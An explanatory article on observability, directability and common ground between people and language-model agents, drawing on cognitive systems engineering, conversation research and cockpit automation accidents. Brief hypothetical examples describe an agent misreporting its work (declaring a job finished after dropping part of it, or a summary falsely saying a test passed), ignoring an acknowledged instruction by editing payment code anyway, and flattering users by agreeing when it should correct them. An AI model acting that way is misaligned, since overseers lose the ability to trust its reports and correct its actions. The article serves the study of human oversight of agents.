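# Observability, directability and common ground in work with AI agents

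## Joint activity and language-model agents

Observability, directability and common ground are properties that researchers use to judge how well a machine works alongside people. Observability is how well a person can see what the machine has done, is doing and will do next, in relation to the task. Directability is how well a person can change what the machine is doing as conditions and priorities change. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and rely on to coordinate. The first two terms belong to cognitive systems engineering, a field that grew out of safety science in the early 1980s as computers took over more control of safety-critical systems. The third comes from psychologist Herbert Clark's work on conversation. All three now apply to language-model agents, programs in which a language model works toward a goal by repeatedly choosing and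 using tools.

According to *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a post on Surfing Complexity, a software engineer's blog, the central idea of cognitive systems engineering is that new automation changes the work people do and creates some entirely new work. Researchers in the field therefore study the joint cognitive system, in which people and machines are treated as one unit and judged by their combined performance. In his 1985 article *Cognitive Technologies*, David Woods argued against the expert systems of the time, whose builders judged them by how often the machine's answer was right. He wanted to judge the person and the machine together, by whether they did better than either could alone. He cited models of an automated monitor that passes its alerts to a human decision maker. In these models, the pair could do much better or much worse than the monitor alone, depending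 mainly on how readily the monitor raised an alert, how busy the person was and how the person kept watch. By the same reasoning, an agent's score on a test it takes unaided doesn't establish how well it will do with a person in charge of it.

### What makes work joint

*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extends Clark's account of conversation to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. It sets two criteria for joint activity. The parties must intend to work together, and their work must be interdependent. Two researchers who each write half of a paper and staple the halves together have worked in parallel rather than jointly, because neither one's work depended on the other's.

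Some uses of an agent fail the second criterion too. A person who hands over a task and returns to collect the product has delegated it, with little coordination in between. The work becomes interdependent once the person's priorities change partway through or the agent reaches a choice that only the person can make. The first criterion is harder to apply because it is unclear in what sense a program intends anything. William Clancey objected on similar grounds to talk of "teamwork" with machines and preferred "assistant". Klein and colleagues had some sympathy with him but kept the vocabulary because they thought it would help designers build automation that surprises people less often.

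They illustrate this with a convoy of two cars, an example simplified from a 1991 paper by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. Bob wants to drive home from a party but does not know the way. Alice does, and she is going near his house. It seems enough for Bob to follow her car, but he will lose her if she speeds through traffic or runs a red light, so Alice needs to know that he is behind her. Suppose a friend tells her this, but Bob never learns whether she agreed. When she turns down a series of side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. Or Bob may take one wrong turn, and Alice may drive home because she thinks he now knows the way.

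The two drivers lack a Basic Compact, the usually unspoken agreement to support coordination, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out. Under the Compact, Alice would have to slow down, watch the road behind as well as ahead, and pass up a shorter route if it is harder to follow. Both drivers would have to say so before going their own way. Agreeing once at the party would not be enough, since in Klein and colleagues' account the participants keep renewing the Compact as they go. An agent that gives up on one of five requested changes and then reports the job as finished has failed to give notice, as Alice does when she drives home without telling Bob.

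### The four requirements

Joint activity requires the Basic Compact, mutual predictability, mutual directability and common ground. Predictability is how well each party can anticipate what the other will do, and for Klein and colleagues it includes estimates of how long an action will take and how difficult it will be. Each party also has a duty to act in ways the other can anticipate. Directability means that each party can deliberately alter what the other is doing when circumstances change. If nothing one partner does affects how the other works, they are not coordinating, even if they share a space. Common ground lets people communicate in very few words. A relay runner who shouts "stick" doesn't need to explain that the baton is coming and that a hand should reach back for it.

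The requirements can conflict. Klein and colleagues observed that a more adaptable agent is usually less predictable, and that people who readily trust a simple, transparent mechanism hesitate to trust a complex one. Language-model agents are highly adaptable and can take on tasks that nobody programmed them for, but this also makes it harder for the person in charge to predict how they will proceed.

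In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) identified two properties that designers should build into machines from the beginning: observability and directability. They argued that investigators tend to blame "human error" when a joint system fails, although many such systems work only because resourceful people make up for uncommunicative and uncooperative machines. Their definition of observability requires that users can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next, both in relation to the state of the process it is working on. Directability means that users can redirect the machine "fluently" when they see a need to step in, which requires much more than an off switch.

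Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, turned the two properties into questions that a supervisor should be able to answer easily. For observability, these include what the automation is doing now, what it will do next and why it did what it just did. For directability, they are how to get it to do what is wanted and how to stop what it is doing. The article concerns automation that has great authority, shows people little of what it is doing and is hard to redirect. Such automation can act correctly on its own model of the world when that model is wrong, and someone then has to notice and step in.

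### Why a log is not enough

Software engineers usually use "observability" in a different sense, to refer to tools that collect, query and display a running system's logs, which are time-stamped records of events, and traces, which follow one request through the system's parts. Surfing Complexity's *Why you can't buy an observability solution off the shelf* (2023) drew on cognitive systems engineering to explain why such tools fall short even at helping operators find out why a system is behaving as it is. To do that, an operator has to move between the system's purpose, the parts that serve it and the details of each part. Suppose a system that builds and checks software starts its checks but never registers that they have finished. The operator needs a way to get from "the checks are stuck" to the component responsible. Providing one takes engineers who know the system and have some understanding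 of how operators diagnose problems, and a vendor's tool supplies neither kind of knowledge.

Even a complete log of the commands an agent has run may not let the reader tell what it will do next. The model generates each step only when it gets there, usually with some randomness, so the log cannot include the next step in advance. Many agents write out a plan first, which helps, but the model may depart from it. The log also lists individual actions, such as files opened and commands run, while the person wants to know whether the agent is still pursuing the right goal and how much work is left.

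Agents can also produce more output than people have time to read. Economists at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated how long its staff would need to read everything their agents produced in a week. According to Surfing Complexity's report on their paper, the estimate was 12 hours for marketing and communications and 424 hours for engineering and research, though a week has only 168 hours. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token (the unit of text that a model processes), so 424 hours of reading corresponds to roughly 8.5 million tokens. Anthropic uses agents unusually heavily, but at that volume its staff cannot supervise them by reading everything.

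A supervisor needs to see what is coming. Woods (2025) proposed "What's Next" diagrams in the seminar slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*. These diagrams show what the software agents in a group are about to do alongside the other events under way. He says that only custom-made examples exist so far, with no tooling that works at scale.

### How a language-model agent works

The model in an agent only produces text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its history and connects it to the user. Suppose that someone at an online shop asks a coding agent to repair the checkout page, whose automated tests have begun to fail. In a typical design the work goes like this:

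1. **Goal.** The person types the request. It may say a good deal about the page and nothing about the sale that starts at noon.
2. **Context window.** The harness places the request in the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account when it produces its next output. Standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools go in as well.
3. **Tool call.** The model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs, for instance the command that runs the tests. Nothing has happened outside the model yet. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, and then runs it, blocks it or holds it until a person allows it.
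4. **Result.** The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context window: two tests failed, with these error messages.
5. **Next step.** The model works from the window again, which is now longer, and produces another call, perhaps to open a file or change a line. Steps 3 to 5 may repeat hundreds of times. If the window fills up, the harness has to cut or summarise older material, and an instruction from the first few minutes can disappear along the way.
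6. **Stop.** The loop ends when the model produces a closing message with no tool call in it, when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or cost, or when the person halts it.

A person can check on the agent at any point in this loop, but sees only what the harness displays. The interface designer decides whether that is every command, a one-line summary or a spinning icon.

An approval gate is a point between a tool call and its execution where the agent must wait for a person to allow the action. It is the last chance to prevent the action's effects. The person often sees one command and two buttons. Woods described much the same arrangement in 1985, in a computer consultant whose user could only accept or reject its answer. He warned of a double bind in which users are responsible for the outcome but have little practical authority over it, so they either reject whatever the machine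 offers or stop exercising judgement and accept everything. He also noted that little was known about how well people detect another decision maker's mistakes.

A person can interrupt an agent at any time, but the effects vary. The harness can cut off the model in the middle of its output or, in many cases, end a running command. It cannot by itself restore a deleted file or recall an email. If the person at the shop types "leave the payment code alone until after the sale", the message has no effect until the harness adds it to the context window and the model next runs. The model will then probably follow it, but is not certain to. By contrast, a permission rule in the harness that blocks edits to the payment files holds whatever the model produces. Klein and colleagues saw the same advantage in what they called policies, which are limits on an agent's behaviour that people can change while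 it runs and that software outside the agent enforces. A faulty agent cannot exempt itself from such a limit, but somebody has to think of the limit before it is needed.

The person can also answer a question, which the model generates instead of its next action, and the loop waits for the reply. In most designs this depends on the model detecting that something is missing. If the request never mentioned the noon sale and nothing in the files hints at it, nothing in particular prompts the model to generate a question.

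Each of these openings has a coordination cost, the time and attention that people and machines spend on signalling, monitoring, asking and answering. Klein and colleagues listed four kinds, and all have counterparts in the checkout example. Synchronisation costs arise when the agent sits idle at an approval gate while its user is in a meeting. Communication costs include the user's time writing the request and reading the report. Redirection costs arise when work continues in the old direction after the priorities have changed. Diagnosis costs arise when the page breaks again and someone has to find out which of two hundred steps caused it. Spending too little effort on coordination is also risky, since parties who signal too little are more likely to have a breakdown.

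Agents at Anthropic spend more time waiting for human input than working, according to a company paper discussed on the blog Surfing Complexity, and they are poor at conveying which requests matter. One engineer compared them to children who raise the same alarm over an unopened juice box as over a bleeding finger. The blogger traced the problem to two of the ten challenges for automation set out by Klein and his co-authors. Both require an agent to have some model of the people it works with, without which it has no good basis for deciding when a question is worth an interruption.

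## How people build common ground, and whether a machine can take part

A listener may not hear what someone says, or may misunderstand it, so people check that they have been understood as they go. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, called this process grounding. Klein and colleagues built on their account when they asked what a machine would need to work with people.

### How a contribution gets accepted

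In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. She pauses and says "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she answers "no". Clark and Brennan argue that he had not yet asked his question when he finished the sentence, because she had not yet understood it. In their terms, he had made a presentation, which became a contribution to the conversation only when she accepted it.

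Both phases depend on evidence that the listener has understood. The speaker presents an utterance, assuming that he can believe the listener has understood it if she gives strong enough evidence. The listener accepts the utterance by giving that evidence, assuming that he will then believe, as she does, that she has understood. When the speaker stops, she may not have noticed that he spoke, or she may have noticed without catching the words, or caught the words without grasping what he meant. The woman in the example had understood the start of the question but had heard the end without understanding it, so she asked about the end.

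People never understand each other perfectly, so they settle for meeting what Clark and Brennan call the grounding criterion, which is that both parties believe the listener has understood well enough for current purposes. The criterion depends on the purpose. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, but people don't do this with gossip. Two people in the same conversation can also hold different criteria. A father teaching his five-year-old a game may keep testing the boy long after the boy thinks he has understood.

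People in conversation look for positive evidence that they have been understood, because if they looked only for signs of trouble, they would accept a good deal that they had little reason to believe. A listener can give this evidence by continuing to pay attention or by saying "uh huh". Taking the next step in the conversation is better evidence, because it shows how she understood the previous one. When Groucho Marx says he wants Chico to meet Mr. Jones, Chico asks where he should meet him, which reveals the misunderstanding.

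A language-model agent can easily reply "Understood, I'll leave the payment code alone" and then edit that code anyway, so this acknowledgement is weak evidence that it understood. Its next tool call is better evidence, provided the interface shows the call and the user can read it.

Clark and Brennan also explain why people give such rough instructions. Speakers try to minimise the total work that they and the listener do before the listener accepts what was said, rather than to produce a perfect sentence. In one example, a speaker gets as far as "That tree has, uh, uh", and the other supplies "tentworms". By the same principle, a vague request makes sense as long as the partner will ask about the gaps. People who give an agent a one-line request are relying on a habit that works with people, and they are worse off for it if the agent fills the gaps with guesses.

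### What the medium costs

Grounding costs more in some media than in others. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have:

- the parties share a physical environment;
- they can see each other;
- they can hear each other;
- each message arrives roughly as its sender produces it;
- both can send and receive at once;
- turns stay in order;
- the receiver can review earlier messages;
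- the sender can revise a message before sending it.

Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties and email has only the last two. When a medium lacks a property, some ways of grounding take more effort. The speaker does the work of formulating and producing an utterance, and the addressee does the work of receiving and understanding it. The two share seven other burdens: starting up, delay, poor timing, changing speakers, showing things, making mistakes and repairing them.

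People accept some of these burdens to reduce others. A pause that would be awkward on the telephone goes unnoticed in email, so the writer can take time over each sentence. But it takes a lot of effort for the other person to repair a misunderstanding by email, so writers try to prevent them. When it is hard to change speakers, people try to do more in each turn.

Typing to an agent falls somewhere between live chat and email. The user can revise a message before sending it and reread the exchange afterwards, but once the agent starts work, long stretches may pass without a message. By Clark and Brennan's reasoning, we would expect users to put more into the first message than they would in conversation, and to find misunderstandings harder to correct later on. An email exchange pauses until someone replies, but an agent that has misread a request keeps acting on the misreading, and each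 step adds something to undo.

### What the parties share

Klein and colleagues open their chapter with two anesthesiologists who needed very few words to bring each other up to date. Their patient's surgeons were about to clip an aneurysm, a weak bulge in an artery of the brain. The senior anesthesiologist had gone to check on another case when the patient's heart rate fell. His junior colleague treated the fall and paged him, but the treatment overshot and the heart began to race. The senior doctor looked at the monitors as he came back in and said, "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the heart was beating too fast. His colleague replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", or too slow. They could then start working out together why the rate had dropped.

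Klein and colleagues, following Clark, divide common ground into three parts, and the doctors' exchange draws on all of them. Initial common ground is the general knowledge, job conventions and familiarity with each other's habits that the parties bring with them. Both doctors knew that in this operation a slow heart is worse than a fast one. The second part is the public events since the activity began. The senior doctor had missed the most important of these and learned of it from the reply. The third part is the current state of the activity, which both could read off the monitors. Seeing the same state can mislead people, because they may wrongly assume that they interpret it the same way. A racing heart on the monitor looks like the original problem to someone who does not know that it is an after-effect of the treatment.

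An agent has some counterpart to each part of common ground: what its model absorbed in training, the record of events in its context window, and the current state of the files, which it can inspect. In *Common Ground* (2025), Herbert Clark nevertheless doubts that a chatbot can share very much common ground with people. He separates personal common ground, which comes from experiences particular people have had together, from communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same community, such as dentists or Californians. Chatbots have no biography and belong to no community except that of English speakers, so a nuclear physicist can't tell whether to talk to one about quarks as she would to a colleague.

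Even when the model knows the physics, she has difficulty judging what she can leave unsaid. She can judge this at once when she meets a fellow physicist, but a model's good answer about quarks tells her much less about what it will know on the next topic. Personal common ground looks more attainable for an agent than Clark allows, since hours of work on one project leave a detailed record of joint events, though how much of that record survives depends on the harness.

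Clark's formal treatment helps to show what can go wrong there. Suppose Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. For this to be common ground, it is not enough that each expects to be there. Each must also take it that the other expects it, that the other takes the first to expect it, and so on without end. Four levels of this come to 30 propositions for two people and more than 11,000 for a group of ten, and nobody's mind works through them. The philosopher David Lewis offered a finite alternative in which common ground rests on a shared basis, here the spoken agreement. It requires three things:

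1. Each party has the information that the basis holds.
2. The basis indicates to each that both have this information.
3. The basis indicates to each the thing agreed, here the meeting at noon.

A typed instruction to an agent can serve as such a basis. The user sees it on the screen, and the harness puts it in the agent's context window. If the harness later shortens the window and drops the instruction, the first condition fails on the agent's side. The user's screen still shows the instruction, so the user has no reason to repeat it.

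Klein and colleagues hold that common ground is always eroding in this way, among people too. In a pattern they call the "Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown", one party wrongly believes that another has some information. The other doesn't know that he should have it, so he doesn't ask, and the first party takes the lack of questions as proof that he has it. In their example, Gary asks Dave to repeat in Vienna a talk that Gary gave in Scotland, and tells an associate, Veronica, to send Dave the presentation. Gary means everything he used, including the handouts for an exercise, but Veronica sends only the slides. Dave confirms that he has received them, and nobody notices that the handouts are missing until Gary drops in the day before the trip.

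Klein and colleagues doubt that repeating the request back would have helped, because Veronica would have done so only if she had felt unsure. They think Gary should have told her the purpose of the request, which was for Dave to run the same session in Vienna. The same advice applies to agents. A user who asks an agent to repair the checkout page without mentioning the noon sale is in Gary's position, and if the agent starts work without asking questions, the user will take that as confirmation that it understood.

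### Ten challenges for automation

In 2004 Klein and his co-authors turned these ideas into ten challenges for people who design automation. They fall into four groups.

| Concern | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|
| Observing | Act predictably, and anticipate what people will do |
| | Make its status and intentions obvious |
| | Interpret people's signals about their own status and intentions |
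| Directing | Accept direction as conditions change |
| | Negotiate over goals |
| | Plan together with people, keeping the plan open to revision |
| Sharing understanding | Enter into the Basic Compact |
| | Model what the other participants intend and are doing |
| Controlling cost | Help direct attention to what matters |
| | Help keep the cost of coordination down |

Several of these depend on information passing from the person to the machine. Observability usually means what the person can see, but a good partner also notices when the people it works with pause or change pace. Even among people, putting information on a shared display doesn't establish that everyone has seen it. At an Army exercise that Klein and his co-authors watched, a critical event appeared on a large common display, and the brigade commander still called one of his staff because he couldn't tell whether the man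 had seen it.

The planning challenge was aimed at the software of the time, which took in a set of goals and put out a complete plan, as if no one would need to discuss it afterwards. Directing attention is also hard, because the right moment depends on what else is going on. The usual device is an alarm that goes off when a value crosses a fixed threshold, and it tends to go off either so early that it becomes a nuisance or so late that the person has no time to prepare.

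Progress on one challenge can set back another. The more an agent adapts to its operator's way of working, the less predictable it becomes, and the more reluctant the operator may be to change that way of working for fear of confusing matters further. The two then stop learning from each other. Every status message makes the agent a little easier to observe, but also takes some of the attention the person needs to observe anything. A good model of the user would reduce the number of messages, but building one requires asking questions, which also interrupt the user. No design satisfies all ten challenges at once, so a designer has to decide which failures matter most in the work at hand, and the right choice for a coding assistant may be wrong for an aircraft.

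### Teammate or tool

Klein and colleagues expected that some agents might one day enter a Basic Compact "with diminished capability", much as a young child can belong to a team. Such an agent would take language too literally, anticipate poorly and miss nuance. They gave the example of an online route finder, which could offer the fastest or shortest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on what the traveller knows of the area and which landmarks she would recognise. Charles Billings, who wrote a 1997 book on aviation automation, and David Woods went further, arguing that people and machines are so unequal in their skill at coordinating that designing teams of the two will always be difficult.

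Some of the reasons given in 2004 for doubting that machines could take part are weaker now. A language model can respond to a plain-language request for the least confusing route with a sensible question about landmarks, so taking requests too literally is no longer the obvious complaint. But the model has to be told what the traveller knows, or find it in some record, whereas a neighbour giving directions would often know already.

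Computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2022), in *Teammates and Tele-bots*, would rather not try to make computers into teammates. He argues in an extract published as *Hitting the Books* that computers are very different from human teammates, and that promising users a teammate may mislead and disappoint them. He prefers "tele-bots", a word for devices under human control. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the University of Maryland's human-computer interaction laboratory (HCIL), takes the same approach. It recommends "supertools" and tele-operated devices as design models, and says that a high level of automation is compatible with a high level of human control.

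Much of the list still applies even if the objection is accepted. Someone who operates a tele-bot still needs to see what it is doing and change its course. But the machine no longer has to enter into the Basic Compact, model the user or negotiate over goals, so the person must notice and repair every misunderstanding. That seems a reasonable demand with a device that responds to each movement of a hand, but a heavy one with an agent that works unattended for hours. Shneiderman's warning about false expectations is still sound. A user who thinks of an agent as a colleague may count on it to speak up before it abandons part of a job, but calling it a colleague doesn't make it do so.

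Renaming the machine may not change how people treat it. Clark thinks people pretend that an artificial agent is a real one of an unusual kind, and try to build common ground with it on that basis. An agent that answers in sentences encourages this pretence.

Others have tried to move past the choice between tool and teammate. *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), a discussion on a human factors society's forum, counters the argument that machines lack robust mental models with the example of search and rescue dogs, which work in teams with people without having human minds. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, find the debate "quite sterile" and propose the "sidekick" as a model instead. The dogs show that a partner can be useful without human understanding, but a dog's handler has trained with it and learned to read it, so the example doesn't show that a language model is such a partner.

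### Does a more capable machine need less coordination?

Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs "teaming intelligence", the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence. People set the goals, watch for anomalies and take over when automation fails, so they remain part of the system even when its designers planned as if they were not. Much of the investment in automation nevertheless reflects the hope that nobody will need to coordinate with a machine once it is good enough. Comparisons between people and machines also tend to set real human failures against an imagined perfect machine.

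Their best case is a planner that NASA fielded in 2002 for its Mars rovers. Engineers entered the day's activities, typically 500 to 700 of them with about as many constraints, and pressed a button marked "Plan All" to get the plan with the most science in it. They nicknamed the software the blender because it scrambled the order of activities and produced plans they could hardly check or change. They asked for a way to pin activities in place. The interface specialists whom NASA brought in concluded that pinning would not fix the underlying problem, and they worked with the planner's developers on an algorithm that improved the overall plan while moving people's placements as little as possible. The teams then produced plans much faster than anyone had expected, and NASA kept the system for later missions. Vera led the development of mission software at NASA, including for the rovers, so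 this is an insider's account, and it includes no measurements. Still, the planner succeeded because its developers changed how it worked with people, without making it any more capable.

Johnson and Vera's other cases are weaker. The US Navy's littoral combat ship was so automated that it needed only about 55 sailors, a third of a frigate's crew. Those sailors had to be more senior, trained for 18 months instead of six, and achieved about a third of what a frigate's crew does. Johnson and Vera blame designers who left the crew out of their requirements, but they admit they have no data on how much effort went into considering the crew, and a crew of that size might achieve a third as much on any ship. They also cite the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which gained maps, progress notices and scheduling as it became more capable, but an owner can ignore most of those features and still have a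 clean floor. Their comparison of cars is out of date. In 2019 they could point out that Tesla was selling cars designed around a driver, while Waymo, which had set out to eliminate the driver, had no commercial product. Waymo has since carried paying passengers with nobody at the wheel.

The claim is testable, though none of these cases tests it. An experimenter would give people a weaker and a stronger agent, each with and without good support for coordination, and measure how well each person and agent perform together. Johnson and Vera's view implies that the support would help more with the stronger agent, while the replacement view implies that it would help less, and eventually not at all. Much would depend on the task. If the task stays the same, a more capable agent probably needs less help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does once it can find its own way back to the charger. But people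 tend to give a better agent longer and less clearly specified work, which leaves more to misunderstand. Both views could therefore be right, the replacement view for fixed tasks and Johnson and Vera's for tasks that grow with the agent's ability.

The other positions vary in how easily they can be tested. Researchers can check whether an agent notices and repairs misunderstandings as often as a person does in the same job, and such experiments with language models have begun, though nobody can confirm that the asymmetry between people and machines will last forever. Researchers can test the Basic Compact by counting specific behaviours, such as how often an agent gives notice before it drops part of a task. To test Shneiderman's preference, an experimenter could give two groups the same model, one through an interface built as a tool and the other through one built as a partner, and record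 which group catches more errors. William Clancey's reason for refusing the word "teamwork" can't be tested in these ways, because he held that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets a party have a project of its own.

### Revisions in 2026

The theory of 1991 and 2004 assumes that repeated checking brings the parties closer together. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, question this for language-model agents. They start from research on team situation awareness, or whether team members perceive the same cues, understand them compatibly and expect the same things to happen next. In that research, team members who compare their understanding correct their errors over time. Lou and colleagues name three sources of uncertainty that may prevent this. An agent can change its course of action partway through a task. Its fluent output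 can hide weak evidence. The agent can also change between sessions, when its maker updates the model, alters its standing instructions or gives it new tools or memory.

Changing an agent's version undermines precedent, which Klein and colleagues list among the devices that hold joint activity together. Once the parties have handled a situation one way, they expect to handle it the same way again. A user who has learned over a month that an agent always asks before deleting files has a precedent with that version of the agent, and may not know when the version changes.

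Lou and colleagues conclude that regular updates may widen a divergence instead of closing it, and that people can share an agent's picture of the situation while losing effective oversight of the agent. This could happen if an agent's summary wrongly reports that a test passed. The user plans the next step around that result, the agent works from that plan, and each later summary agrees with the one before. The paper is a theoretical commentary with no experiment, so it establishes only that this is possible. A researcher could test whether it happens in practice by stopping people at intervals, asking what they expect the agent to do next, and checking whether their answers improve as the updates accumulate.

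Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, who specialize in multi-agent systems, reach a related conclusion in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026). They write that fluent interaction does not by itself establish shared understanding. A model may give a plausible account of what a person wants but fail to keep to it, or to revise it when new evidence arrives. Much of their list of challenges would have been familiar in 2004, including the need to model people and to settle who decides what. They are more pessimistic about having agents ask for permission, which burdens users when it happens often and achieves little when users lack the context, time or expertise to judge.

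Their section on influence and deception has no counterpart among the ten challenges. In 2004 the worry was that machines signalled too little. A language model can sound confident and warm whether or not it is competent at the task, and it can agree with users when it should correct them. In Clark and Brennan's account, a listener gives evidence of understanding because she believes she has understood, so her words are stronger evidence than the same words from a language model.

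Mirsky and colleagues would therefore keep the record of what the person wants outside the conversation. They favour a design in which the language model proposes interpretations and a separate, explicit store holds each one with its evidence and degree of uncertainty. People could inspect the store for contradictions, and the system could use it when applying rules about when to act, ask or hand back control. This comes close to the partner model that the 2004 challenges required, with the language model doing some of the work that once made such models too laborious to build. The model's interpretations still need checking, because recording a wrong guess explicitly does not correct it. Mirsky and colleagues want researchers to judge such systems by whether they anticipate people better, clarify at the right moments and recover from misunderstandings, over time and with different partners.

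## What cockpit accidents and simulator studies found

Airline pilots supervised capable automation decades before language-model agents existed, and much of the case for observability and directability comes from what went wrong in their cockpits. Most of the problems involved the flight management system, a computer that can fly an aircraft along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots type the route, with its speeds and altitudes, into a keyboard unit. For quick changes, they dial a single target, such as a heading, into a separate control panel. Short labels on the flight display show which of the system's many modes is active.

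### Mode errors

A mode error occurs when someone gives a device an instruction that suits one mode while the device is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is a harmless example. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) attributes the crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg in January 1992 to a mode error. The crew meant to program a descent path of about three degrees, which loses roughly 750 feet a minute at a typical approach speed. In the active mode, their entry commanded a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, and the aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

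Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, described a cockpit in which pilots entered vertical speed targets and angle targets through the same display. A vertical speed of "two thousand five hundred feet" and an angle of "two-point-five degrees" sound quite different, but they looked almost the same on that display.

Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, staged the same confusion in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches by commanding a flight path angle, and during one approach an experimenter triggered the vertical speed mode instead. Ten of the 12 failed to notice the high rate of descent before the aircraft was well below its intended path. The sample is small, and because the experimenter introduced the error, the study measured only whether pilots detected it.

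Unlike simple devices, which change mode only when the user changes it, a flight management system also changes mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or its speed becomes unsafe. A pilot can therefore get into trouble by doing nothing. Sarter and Woods argued that supervisors of such systems need "mode awareness", the ability to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do.

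They illustrated this with an A320 that crashed at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Selecting a lower altitude triggered a mode called "open descent" only within that range. This mode set the engines to idle and ignored the altitude limits programmed earlier. Two other control actions could also trigger it. Sarter and Woods inferred that the pilot did not realise how close he was to the old target, so he had no reason to expect a change of mode or to look for one. Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but it was too late to recover with the engines at idle.

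### The pilots' three questions

Earl Wiener, who surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s, wrote that the three most common questions in automated cockpits were "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" About 55% of the pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them. Dekker and Woods later wanted any supervisor to be able to answer very similar questions.

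Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, used "automation surprise" for cases where the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The surprise comes late, after a misunderstanding has opened a gap between what the crew think they have set up and what the system will do. They found the risk greatest when three conditions coincide: the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do.

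To collect examples, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline. The 135 who replied described a wide range of surprises. In 25 reports, pilots could not picture the vertical path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did to follow it. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes that nobody had commanded. For example, if a pilot asked for too steep a climb, the system could switch to a different climb mode to protect the airspeed, and the rate of climb would change dramatically.

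In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. The crew complied but did not change the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft then kept flying level past the point where the display showed the descent beginning. By the time the crew worked out why, it had slowed from 280 knots to 190. Once they started the descent, the computer used an excessive rate of 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its path, and the speed climbed to the aircraft's limit.

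The crew noticed the mismatch because the aircraft did not descend. Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered misunderstandings this way, from the aircraft's behaviour, and seldom from the displays that showed the automation's state. Crews then had less time to recover. One pilot complained that changes could creep in "unless you stare at it".

Only 15% of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those with a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer. Their reports are a good record of the kinds of surprise that occur, but they cannot establish how often surprises occur.

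### What twenty pilots knew about their automation

Sarter and Woods used the catalogue to design an experiment. Twenty airline pilots each flew an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for a living and averaged about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits. The other six were about to finish a stage of their training on it. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controllers, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments.

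Most of the pilots did well on routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. They did much worse in unusual situations and at predicting what the system would do.

| Question put to the pilots | Answers from the 20 |
|---|---|
| How would you abort the takeoff at 40 knots? | 4 would disconnect the automatic throttle at once; 16 left that step out |
| Which two mode labels will appear during the takeoff run? | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
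| When does the mode for abandoning a landing become available? | 5 knew the altitude; 8 knew only that it depended on altitude |
| How would you leave the approach mode once it has locked on? | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |

The takeoff question mattered because the automatic throttle drives the engines towards full thrust until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the levers back before then without disconnecting the automatic throttle, the levers will move forward again. Three of the 16 pilots who missed this step realised their mistake when the experimenters asked about it directly. One of the four who answered correctly did so only because he thought it was standard procedure.

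The experimenters also cut off the radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway. The display indicated the failure by removing some symbols. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays precisely, but they concluded that removing something from a display is a poor way to indicate a fault.

Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots forgot, at least once, to activate the mode that would fly the aircraft to a new target they had entered. Sarter and Woods thought these pilots were treating the system like a human crew member, who would understand that a new target is meant to be flown. Pilots have this common ground with each other but not with the flight management system.

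The two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks, so experience had helped less than one might expect. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots can get by for years with a few familiar methods, so they have little occasion to discover what they don't know.

These figures aren't error rates for ordinary flights. There were only 20 pilots, all volunteers, and the experimenters had chosen situations that earlier pilots had found difficult. In some cases the pilots said what they would do instead of doing it. A later, much larger survey, reported by the Flight Safety Foundation, also found trouble in this area. Of 831 pilots at 11 French and British airlines, 60% reported difficulties with abandoning a landing and climbing away, most often in managing the vertical path or the automation. More than half had flown this manoeuvre fewer than nine times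 in their airline careers.

### How silent compensation leads to an abrupt handover

Automation can also hide a problem by coping with it. Woods and Sarter, citing the cognitive scientist Donald Norman, gave the example of an aircraft whose wings produce unequal lift because of ice or engine trouble. With ice, the sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. More ice collects on one wing than on the other. The icier wing produces less lift, so the aircraft starts to roll towards it.
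2. The autopilot moves the control surfaces to oppose the roll. The wings stay level, and the crew see an aircraft flying normally.
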